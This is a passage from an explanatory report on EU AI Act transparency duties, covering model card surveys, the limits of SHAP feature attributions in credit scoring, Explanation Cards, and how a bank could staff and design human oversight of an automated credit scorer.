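Many cards mentioned safety, bias and limitations without giving details. The cards were also hard to compare because they had 947 different section names between them, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A bank comparing two vendors might have to read both cards in full to find the same fact in each.

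The paper also scores the public documentation of 50 models out of 100 points. Three language models classified each topic, by majority vote, as absent, merely mentioned or covered in detail. A few large developers scored about 80%, while most scored below 60%. The documentation lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 out of a possible 200 across the 50 models. Scoring all 50 cost less than $3, but the method measures whether information is present, not whether it is true.

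Mamirov and colleagues used Annex IV as only one of several sources for their scoring system, so *Studying AI Act Mentions* overstates the connection when it describes their work as a test against Annex IV. The system has no entry for human oversight, which Annex IV requires providers to document. A "compliance" score of 80% means that a developer met 80% of Mamirov and colleagues' criteria, not 80% of the Act's requirements.

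The newest review, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (November 2026), concludes that much of the information the Act requires is missing or incomplete on Hugging Face. It adds that most earlier studies predate the Act's application, and that the few that refer to the Act cover only particular provisions and one type of document. It also cites Yang and colleagues, who found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded data sets but only 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A survey of popular models or data sets will therefore make documentation look more complete than it is across the whole site.

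### Missing sections and empty sections

These surveys combine two different problems. Sometimes the template asks for information and the developer leaves it out, and sometimes the template never asks:

| Information | Does the original template ask for it? | What surveys found | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that affect accuracy | Yes | In none of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues checked | Developers leave it out |
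| Uses to avoid | Yes | Missing from about 40% of the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues checked | Developers leave it out |
| Bias and fairness | Yes | Missing from about 40% of the 100 cards, and often superficial in the rest | Developers leave it out |
| Interpretability | Only as an optional extra | Missing from about 80% of the 100 cards | Both |
| How the developer keeps the model accurate | No | In none of the ten cards | The template |
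| Computing requirements | No | In over 90% of the 100 cards | None, since developers add it anyway |

The two problems need different solutions. A bank can require the vendor by contract to complete every section, and an authority can ask why a provider omitted the results for young applicants. Neither step would add the missing sections on oversight or logs. The vendor's sample card has an entry in all nine parts but still lacks five of the twelve items in Article 13.

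The distinction isn't always clear, because a poor template can discourage people from filling it in. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that cards contain little about ethics partly because the original template leaves ethical considerations vague and puts them near the end. By contrast, cards often list computing requirements even though the template doesn't include them. One likely reason is that engineers can't run a model without knowing what hardware it needs, whereas a missing section on fairness causes them no immediate trouble.

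### Cards for general-purpose models

The surveys give only indirect evidence about high-risk systems. A developer who shares a general-purpose model on Hugging Face is usually not the provider of a high-risk system, and so has no duty to write instructions under Article 13. *Studying AI Act Mentions* therefore links the sections that Liang and colleagues found empty to Annex XI, which sets out the technical documentation for general-purpose models. The surveys also can't show what credit-scoring vendors give their customers privately.

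Different AI systems need different documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* allocates 37 of the 100 points in its scoring system to topics such as biological weapons, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and deceptive behaviour. These hardly arise for a credit scorer with two yes/no inputs, which could lose all 37 points and be just as safe for a bank to use. The scoring system has no entry for how often the model gives the right answer, which is one of the first things the bank needs to know.

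A general-purpose model's card matters more when a provider builds on that model. Suppose the language model that reads the bank statements is OpenAI's GPT-5. Mamirov and colleagues found that GPT-5's documentation had the most extensive safety evaluations of the five leading models they reviewed in late 2025, including tests by outside organisations. These evaluations could help the vendor assess the risk of an attack through a manipulated bank statement.

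Schnurr expects a card for a specific high-risk system to be more focused than one for a general-purpose model, because the specific system's provider knows its intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test every use a customer might think of. If the general-purpose model's card has no section on limitations, the credit-scoring vendor has to find them by testing, and must then describe the ones that affect the bank in its own instructions.

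## What feature attributions show and which duties they support

A model card describes a model in general, so it can't show why one applicant scored 0.50. A feature attribution partly explains a single score by dividing it among the inputs. Attributions can help the vendor with three of the twelve items in Article 13. They are also easy to misread and depend on technical choices that the bank and its applicants rarely see.

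### The Shapley value

SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, builds on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 proposal in game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains that, in a prediction, the players are the values of one applicant's inputs, and the payout is the difference between that applicant's score and the average score. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation below replaces the average score with 0.05, the score of a single reference applicant who has no missed payment and a long-held job.

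The refused applicant has both marks and scores 0.50, so the Shapley values must divide up a difference of 0.45. To find them, change the reference applicant into the refused one, one input at a time, and note how much each change adds to the score. There are two possible orders, and the Shapley value is the average over both:

| Order of the changes | Added by the missed payment | Added by short employment |
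|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 0.10 (from 0.05 to 0.15) | 0.35 (from 0.15 to 0.50) |
| Short employment first | 0.40 (from 0.10 to 0.50) | 0.05 (from 0.05 to 0.10) |
| **Shapley value** | **0.25** | **0.20** |

The two values add up to 0.45. Shapley values always add up to the full difference, which makes them look like an itemised bill.

For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is:

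φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include j. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before j does. With two inputs, each fraction is one half. With 300 inputs, there are 2²⁹⁹ sets for each input, so software either uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees, or estimates the values from a sample.

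### The natural misreading

Removing either the missed payment or the short employment would reverse the bank's refusal, because the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 or 0.15 respectively. But a loan officer who sees "missed payment: 0.25" will probably subtract it from 0.50 and assume that the score without the missed payment would be 0.25, at which the bank would still refuse the loan. The officer could make the same mistake with short employment by subtracting 0.20 to get 0.30, which would also be a refusal.

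If the missed payment on the applicant's record was the bank's own mistake, an officer who did the subtraction would let the refusal stand.

The cause is the interaction between the two inputs. Of the 0.45 difference, 0.30 appears only when both marks are present. The Shapley value assigns half of that 0.30 to each mark, but removing either mark removes all of it.

More careful reading wouldn't solve the problem, because quite different models can produce the same attributions:

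| | Vendor's model | Another possible model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither mark | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score with a missed payment only | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Score with short employment only | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Score with both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value of the missed payment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of short employment | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Outcome with only one mark | Accept | Refuse |

An officer who knows only the score and the attributions can't tell which of these models the bank has bought.

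The vendor could avoid this by running the model again with one input changed and showing the result, such as "without the missed payment: 0.10". With 300 inputs and one alternative value for each, this takes only 300 extra runs per applicant. The changes can't serve as shares of the score, since here they are 0.40 and 0.35, which add up to 0.75 rather than 0.45. But they show the officer how much the score would change if a wrong record were corrected.

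### Which items of Article 13 attributions can support

Whether the law demands explanations of individual outputs is disputed, but a vendor that offers attributions can use them towards three items. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to engineering practices for the Act, links explanation techniques to the same three, as well as to the general duty in Article 13(1). In each case the vendor still has something to write:

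| Item | What attributions provide | What the instructions still need |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(iv) Features that help to explain outputs | A display of each input's contribution | The method, the reference applicant and the known limits of the display |
| (b)(vii) Guidance on interpreting outputs | A starting point for discussing a score | "Do not subtract a contribution from the score. To see the effect of a correction, run the application again." |
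| (d) Human oversight | A technical aid to interpreting scores | Who reviews scores, and how they can overrule or stop the system |

Attributions can't supply the other nine items. This is least obvious for item (b)(v), on performance for particular groups. The vendor's tests found a much higher rate of wrongful refusals among applicants under 25, but age is not an input to the model, so the attributions for the 10,000 test applicants include no number for age.

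The attribution also does not show whether the input data are right for the model. The figure for "missed payment: yes" would still be 0.25 if the bank defined a missed payment differently from the vendor.

### Choices that change the numbers

An attribution compares the applicant with someone else, so it depends on who that is. The refused applicant's score of 0.50 has these Shapley values against different references:

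| Reference | Missed payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Missed payment, long-held job | 0 | 0.35 |
| No missed payment, new job | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over all 10,000 test applicants | 0.23 | 0.17 |

All four rows are correct. If the vendor compares applicants only with others who have missed a payment, the missed payment drops out of the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with an artificial data set of two groups. When the reference changed from one group to the whole data set, almost the entire attribution moved from one input to the other.

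If the reference is a group, the vendor also has to decide how to fill in the inputs outside S. It can draw them from everyone in the group, or only from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already fixed. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, report that researchers are confused about which of these distributions is right. The choice makes no difference in the vendor's test data, because a fifth of applicants have missed a payment whether or not their job is new. But it matters when inputs are related. For example, drawing from everyone could combine an age of 20 with 30 years in the same job, and the attribution would then depend on how the model scores a person who can't exist.

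SHAP attributions can also depend on how the vendor records an input. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained a model to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important input. When the researchers replaced exact ages with 12 equally wide ranges, each represented by its median age, and kept the model the same, age fell to fifth place. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. These results come from two sets of US census data and one type of model, so the size of the effect may differ for credit scoring. But grouping ages is an ordinary step in preparing data, and few people would question it.

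Attribution methods also disagree. Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to the same person and model. SHAP gave the person's age a large share of the attribution, while DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, put capital gains first. The methods measure different things, so both results could be correct. A bank that receives only one result would not know about the other.

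Even with a fixed method, two models that make nearly the same predictions can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the records of diabetes patients. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. In another test, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, so an explanation that looks reasonable is poor evidence that a model works.

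### Explanations between opponents

These choices do little harm when everyone wants the same thing. An engineer looking for errors in a model can try several methods and see what each reveals. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. They contrast it with an adversarial one, such as a refused loan, where the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision and the bank wants it to stand.

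Their argument against relying on attributions in such disputes has four steps:

1. The law wants explanations so that people can contest decisions, among other things, and only a correct explanation helps with that.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so several explanations can be equally defensible.
3. The company that explains the decision chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and can pick a combination that suits it.
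4. Nobody can prove that choice wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

Hwang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for age ranges that make age look less important, while the explanation still matches the model's decision. A lender could use it to hide the role of age without retraining its model. A lender could also change how the model scores combinations of inputs that never occur, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years in one job. This could change the SHAP values without changing any real applicant's score.

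Bordt and colleagues also consider an outside examiner, who must be able to submit test cases and see the results to check whether explanations match the model at all. An examiner with that access, they argue, should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups. With four test cases, the examiner could learn everything about the example credit scorer. Full access to the code and training data would let the examiner rule out crude manipulation, but it still would not single out one explanation as correct.

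The argument is strong for an authority investigating discrimination. It is weaker for an applicant, who can't run tests on the bank's system, and for a loan officer with dozens of cases a day, who may need a quick indication of which record to check. Regulators could also limit the third step by requiring vendors to commit to one method, reference and encoding before sale. Vendors could then no longer choose the most convenient explanation for each complaint, although they could still choose between equally accurate models.

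Bordt and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, treated the developer and the user of a system as one party because their interests usually align. Article 13 treats them separately. The vendor and the bank both want few defaults, so their relationship is partly cooperative. But a vendor that fears losing a sale has a reason to make its model look harmless, and the bank could then unknowingly pass a misleading explanation to applicants.

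### What an attribution reveals about a complex model

Even when the vendor is honest, an attribution may not support the conclusions a loan officer usually wants to draw about other cases, such as the same applicant with a corrected record. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when an explanation can support any such conclusion.

Suppose the officer knows the general kind of model the vendor uses and sees one score. Many models of that kind would have produced the same score. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down the patterns of scores those models could give a random sample of other people. An explanation that rules out none of these patterns is uninformative.

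SHAP is provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, and its depth is the largest number of tests in a row. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its scores for people, real or hypothetical, who share at least one exact input value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put anyone who shares none of those values on a tiny separate branch, with any score, and leave the applicant's SHAP values unchanged. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

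If the officer knows that the tree has a limited depth, SHAP becomes informative. A tree with three levels can produce at most eight different scores, so what it does for one person restricts what it can do for others. This helps less with commercial models, which often add up many trees. A model that combines 100 trees of three levels each is equivalent to a single tree of up to 300 levels. The proof would then need a sample of about 2³⁰⁰ people, so the guarantee would have no practical use.

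The negative result rests on three assumptions:

- **The data are tables of numbers that vary continuously,** such as exact incomes, so two people almost never share a value. The example scorer has only yes/no inputs and falls outside the theorem. Its attributions are informative, since they reveal that a missed payment alone scores 0.05 more than short employment alone. They still don't show whether the bank would accept either applicant.
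- **The officer knows nothing about the model beyond its general type.** A vendor can change this by supplying more information.
- **The officer wants certainty.** Someone who thinks that most vendors' models behave smoothly could still treat an attribution as weak evidence. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions based on probability to future work.

They recommend attributions for exploring data and finding errors in code. They also stress that an explanation can be informative without being helpful, as the two models with identical Shapley values illustrate.

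### Correlated inputs and the claim of a breach

Another problem is that feature rankings can change when a vendor retrains a model in which two inputs carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the model is trained 20 times on the same data, with only the random starting point changed, SHAP might rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the other half.

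The paper proves that no ranking of inputs can have all three of these properties:

- faithful: it matches the order of importance in each model;
- stable: it stays the same for every model that the training could produce;
- complete: it decides which of any two inputs is more important.

The theorem assumes only that training can produce two models that put the correlated inputs in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of the inputs first, and a stable ranking must keep it first for both models, so the ranking is wrong about one of them. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, so the assumption often holds in practice.

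The paper concludes from this theorem that unstable rankings breach Article 13(1), but that conclusion does not follow.

Article 13(1) concerns the system the provider supplies, so it doesn't require an explanation to stay the same across every model the provider might have trained instead. The theorem allows a ranking calculated from the model the bank uses to be both faithful and complete. The theorem also concerns the overall importance of inputs across many people, whereas a loan officer has to interpret one score. And a provider can meet Article 13(1) with other information, so an unreliable ranking would not prove a breach unless deployers needed the ranking.

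The paper also attributes a passage on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to item (b)(ii), but in the European Commission's edition it is in (b)(iii). The difference affects what a provider must disclose. Under (b)(iii), the vendor would have to mention unstable rankings if they could lead to a risk to people's rights, for example because the bank gives applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal. A correlation between two inputs would not by itself require disclosure. The paper describes its legal analysis as an interpretation that no authority has reviewed.

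If the vendor's instructions state that missed payments matter most, one of its quarterly updates could make that statement false. The instructions would then no longer meet Article 13(2), which requires them to be correct. The vendor should therefore recalculate the ranking after each update or leave it out of the instructions.

As a remedy, the paper recommends averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. The average suits a general statement about which inputs tend to matter. The paper also recommends that deployers use it for decisions about customers, which is harder to justify. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure actually applied to the person's data, and an average would mostly describe models that never scored the applicant.

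### Explanation Cards

If attributions mislead because recipients know too little about the model, the provider could supply the missing information. Günther and several co-authors, two of whom also worked on the 2022 critique, propose this in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. An Explanation Card accompanies one explanation and states which conclusions that explanation supports. The provider does the extra analysis because it has access to the model.

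For advice on how to obtain a different decision, the card includes a stability region, the range of changes within which the advice still works. The paper's sample card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutsche Marks in it. The advice also works for any larger amount, regardless of the applicant's housing. It may fail if the applicant opens a checking account, changes jobs or has more dependants. The provider can read this region from the branches of the tree, so it is exact. For a neural network, the provider would need another way to establish it.

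The card for SHAP is more complicated. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease. The SHAP value of age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the first patient at 53. This can be wrong, because a change in age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs. In one of the paper's plots, the SHAP value of age rises with age among similar patients, while the first patient's predicted risk falls as age increases.

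To detect such cases, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient and plots their SHAP values against age. It then varies each patient's age, keeps everything else fixed and records how the prediction changes. The largest and smallest changes form two dotted lines around the plot, called the error envelope. If the lines are close together, the plot is a fair guide to how age affects the prediction for these patients. If they are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge the effect of age. The paper's examples include a narrow and a wide envelope for the same model, so a provider can't check one patient and assume that the plot is reliable for the others.

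For the credit scorer, the envelope would show that removing a missed payment lowers the score by between 0.10 and 0.40. This range is less tidy than a single contribution of 0.25, but it would discourage an officer from subtracting 0.25 to estimate the score without the missed payment.

The paper's theorems connect the cards to the definition of informative explanations:

| If the provider establishes that | Then |
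|---|---|
| advice on changing a decision has a stability region | the advice is informative, however small the region is |
| SHAP values vary little among similar people | the SHAP values are informative, provided the total variation is small enough |
| each SHAP value depends almost only on its own input within a region | the model nearly adds up separate effects there, so the plots roughly show how predictions change |

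To illustrate the second guarantee, suppose an applicant scores 0.34, and the SHAP values of all similar applicants differ from this applicant's by at most 0.10 in total. Their scores must then lie between 0.24 and 0.44, so the bank would refuse all of them. If the total were 0.30, the scores could lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, and the officer would learn almost nothing. Both explanations count as informative under the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the limit holds for everyone in the region, whereas the check in the heart-disease card covers only 50 patients.

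The third guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. If each SHAP value typically varies by 0.01 for reasons other than its own input, the theorem limits the typical error to 0.02 for a model with two inputs. With 300 inputs the limit is 3, and a limit that large is useless for a score between 0 and 1. The actual error may be much smaller, but the provider would have to measure it.

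The paper reports no user studies and leaves them to future work, so it is unknown whether doctors or loan officers would understand the cards or make fewer mistakes with them. The advice card is in plain language, but a full SHAP card has a separate plot for every input, and a loan officer would not read 300 plots. The region can also be broader than "similar patients" suggests, and on one card it covers men aged 29 to 62.

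The paper argues that the cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and give deployers material for explanations under Article 86. The first claim is reasonable for items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii), because a card describes both the explanation and its limits. The paper also suggests that cards help deployers understand the limits of the system's performance. But a narrow error envelope shows that a plot matches the model, not how often the model misses heart disease, so the provider still has to supply the error rates.

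### Language models

Most of these results concern tabular data and do not carry over directly to language models. Günther and colleagues leave text to future research, and the existing Explanation Cards cover only tabular data. *The Attribution Impossibility* notes that a formal result for attention, the mechanism many language models use to weigh the words in a text, would need different assumptions. It did test a simpler text model that counts words, using newsgroup posts. When the researchers retrained that model, the most important word was unstable for 60% of the posts.

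The same choices arise with text, because a method that measures a word's importance has to remove or replace the word, and the result depends on what takes its place. If the vendor's language model flags a missed payment, an attribution might highlight one line of the bank statement. The officer would do better to read that line and check whether the payment was late.

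## What instructions for human oversight must add

A loan officer who suspects that the software misread a bank statement needs time to check it and the authority to overrule the score. Model cards and feature attributions provide neither. Article 13(3)(d) requires the vendor's instructions to describe the human oversight measures in Article 14.

### Who designs the oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. A vendor that knows its software misreads bank statements should therefore improve the software first, and rely on loan officers only to catch the mistakes it can't eliminate.

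The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can use either or both of two kinds:

- measures they build into the system, where technically feasible, such as a button for overruling a score;
- measures they leave to the deployer, such as having an officer check every refusal.

The provider has to identify both kinds of oversight measure before it sells the system. A vendor that wrote only "the bank is responsible for human oversight" would not have identified any measures for the bank to take. Article 13(3)(d), in the European Commission's edition, does not distinguish between the two kinds, so the instructions must describe the bank's measures as well as the on-screen controls.

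The vendor doesn't have to decide how many officers the bank employs, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff. A full oversight procedure therefore needs input from both companies.

Article 14 sets an extra requirement for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, that does not apply to credit scoring. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

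### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must make possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the credit scorer, the vendor could support them like this:

| Ability | What the vendor could build in | What it could ask the bank to do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A chart of each day's refusal rate | Investigate any day on which the rate doubles |
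| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A screen that hides the score until the officer has opened the file | Train officers on cases the scorer got wrong |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A button that recalculates the score with one input changed | Check that new officers know what a score of 0.15 means |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button for overruling a score, even after the refusal letter has gone out | Let officers use it without a manager's approval |
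| (e) Intervene in the system, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that sends new applications to officers | Decide who may press it, and plan for the extra work |

The vendor's sample instructions contain only one line on oversight, about overruling scores from the decision screen. It covers part of (d) and none of the other four.

The instructions need to state what happens to applications that arrive while the credit scorer is off, because stopping it doesn't automatically leave it in a safe state. If the bank's software treated a missing score as a refusal, an officer who pressed the stop button would cause the bank to refuse everyone.

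Ability (b) is the weakest of the five, because it covers awareness of automation bias but not resistance to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contracts and AI oversight, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper concludes that Article 14 anticipates this failure but can't prevent it. A vendor could arguably satisfy (b) with a warning in the training material, even if officers kept accepting wrong scores.

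*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* also argues that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. This fits the wording, under which overseers must be "enabled" to override it. The Act therefore doesn't clearly require the bank to check every refusal. But an officer who has thirty seconds per case has no good basis for deciding whether to override the system, even if the override button works.

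### A procedure for the bank

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 sets out what an oversight procedure should look like. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more detail in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is a self-assessment tool for those institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but a bank could use much of it.

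Suppose the credit scorer recommends 400 refusals a day. Drawing on the checklist and the vendor's instructions, the bank could write this procedure:

| Question | The bank's procedure | What a model card or attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases? | Every score of 0.20 or above, before the bank sends a refusal | The cut-off used in testing |
| Who reviews them? | A loan officer who has not dealt with the applicant before | Nothing |
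| With what training? | One day on the scorer's limits, then 20 practice files, some with errors. Officers repeat the practice after each model update that changes how the scorer behaves. | Error rates to use in the course |
| With what authority? | Officers can overrule a score without approval, and the bank sets no target for how often they do | Nothing |
| How fast? | Six minutes per file, no more than 60 files per officer a day, and a decision within two working days. If the queue grows, applicants wait and the bank tells them so. | Nothing |
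| On what evidence? | The bank statement and employment record first, then the score | The contribution of each input to the score |
| When should they overrule? | When a record is wrong, or the file contains a good reason to lend that the scorer can't take into account | Known weaknesses of the model |
| How do they overrule or stop the system? | They press "overrule" and give a reason. Any officer can stop the scorer after finding the same error in three files, and new applications then go to manual assessment. | Nothing |
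| What does the bank record? | The score, decision, reason, officer and time taken. A second officer reviews 40 of the files again without seeing the first decision. | Nothing |

The bank can't write all of this alone. The vendor has to supply the buttons, describe the scorer's known failures and provide practice files. It should also report how long officers in its own tests took to check a file, since the six-minute figure would otherwise be a guess.

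The row on evidence matters because an officer cannot identify mistaken refusals from the example scorer's scores and attributions alone. Everyone it refuses has both marks against them, so they all have the same score and the same attribution.

In the earlier example, 40 of 540 refusals rested on bank statements that the language model had misread. At 400 refusals a day, that would be about 30 mistaken refusals, which an officer can find by opening the statements.

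### Whether five officers are enough

At six minutes each, 400 refusals take 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. That is the full working day of five officers, provided they take no breaks, attend no meetings and do nothing else. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods after high-stakes decisions. With the limit of 60 files a day, which is six hours of review, the bank needs more people:

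| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Officers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of uninterrupted review | 400 | 5 |
| At most 60 files per officer | 400 | 7 |
| The same limit, plus 40 second reviews | 440 | 8 |
| The same limit, with two independent reviews of every refusal | 800 | 14 |

These figures leave out holidays and sick leave. The last row applies another checklist item, that more than one person should independently review decisions that have legal effects or greatly affect people's rights. Few banks would pay for this on ordinary consumer loans, and Article 14 requires it only for remote biometric identification.

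If the bank assigned three officers to the work, each with six hours for reviews, they would have 2.7 minutes per refusal. The written procedure could stay the same, and the officers would still click through every file. The review times the bank records would be the clearest sign that they had stopped reading the statements.

The bank could also reduce the work by asking applicants to confirm a missed payment before an officer sees the file, or by having officers review only refusals where the language model was unsure of what it read. The second option saves time only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, which the vendor would have to show.

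### The draft standard on human oversight

Europe's standards bodies are writing a technical standard on this subject, prEN 18229-3. It still appears to be a draft, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it under its draft number. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, says the draft is published on 7 August 2026 and the public enquiry ends on 7 October.

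DIN publishes the table of contents for free, but sells the draft from €105.20. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body, has a link for people who want to read the draft and comment on it. The headings below are therefore only a guide to the topics, and the questions are a guess at what each might mean for the credit scorer:

| Heading in the draft | Question for the vendor's instructions |
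|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long does an officer have before the refusal takes effect? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Does the bank refuse anyone instantly online, before an officer could step in? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when 600 refusals arrive in a day, or two officers disagree? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How many of the scorer's mistakes may the vendor leave for officers to catch? |
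| Testing for automation bias | How often do officers accept a score that is wrong? |
| Training material for designated persons | Which practice files come with the system? |
| Disregard, override, reverse | Can an officer ignore a score, change the outcome, and undo a refusal already sent? |
| Safe state transition | Where do applications go when someone stops the scorer? |

The draft also divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For the credit scorer, officers might do all three by rechecking old decisions, responding when the refusal rate jumps, and watching the queue during the day.

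The headings on residual risk and automation bias would change current practice if the text under them is strict. Vendors can now leave nearly all oversight to their customers. A limit on residual risk could stop vendors from relying on officers to catch frequent errors. A requirement to test for automation bias would mean observing people at work, because a model card cannot replace that observation.

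According to BSI, the standard is mainly for providers. It may therefore specify what the vendor should offer but not how many officers the bank should hire. Its clause on instructions for use is less than two pages long, so most of the detail must come from the clauses on the measures themselves.

Human oversight now has its own part of the standard, but in December 2025 the human oversight guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to a draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency. AESIA offers its guideline as practical advice until harmonised standards are ready. A separate international draft, described in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comments until February 2026.

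### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Most of the experiments below give little support to the assumption that officers who see the reasons for a score will notice when it is wrong. Vendors often present explanations as an aid to oversight on that assumption.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested it with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the AI's predictions were systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these results:

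| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

Clinicians did much worse with the biased AI than on their own, and the explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. That recovery was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it does show that explanations of this kind fell far short of offsetting the harm.

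*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a smaller experiment that had a similar result with a working AI. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's predictions, then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and to 88.5% with the heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant, and because the heat maps always came last, practice could explain some of it.

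The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied decisions closer to the bank's. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

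One group decided without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic counted for or against an applicant, so participants could see a woman lose points for her gender.

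The warning and the explanation did not prevent discrimination. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

When the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following it. The study can't isolate the effect of explanations because everyone who used an AI saw them.

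Officers who check one file at a time may also be unable to detect discrimination. They can't tell from a single file, for example, that the credit scorer wrongly refuses young applicants more often than older ones. The bank's procedure therefore needs a further step, such as comparing refusals by age each month. The bank should also compare overrides by age, since officers could overrule scores more often for applicants who resemble them.

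In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving people clear guidelines and data on their own performance and possible biases. The bank's procedure therefore includes a row on when to override scores, because officers who are told only that they may do so each have to invent their own rule.

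#### Experiments with attributions

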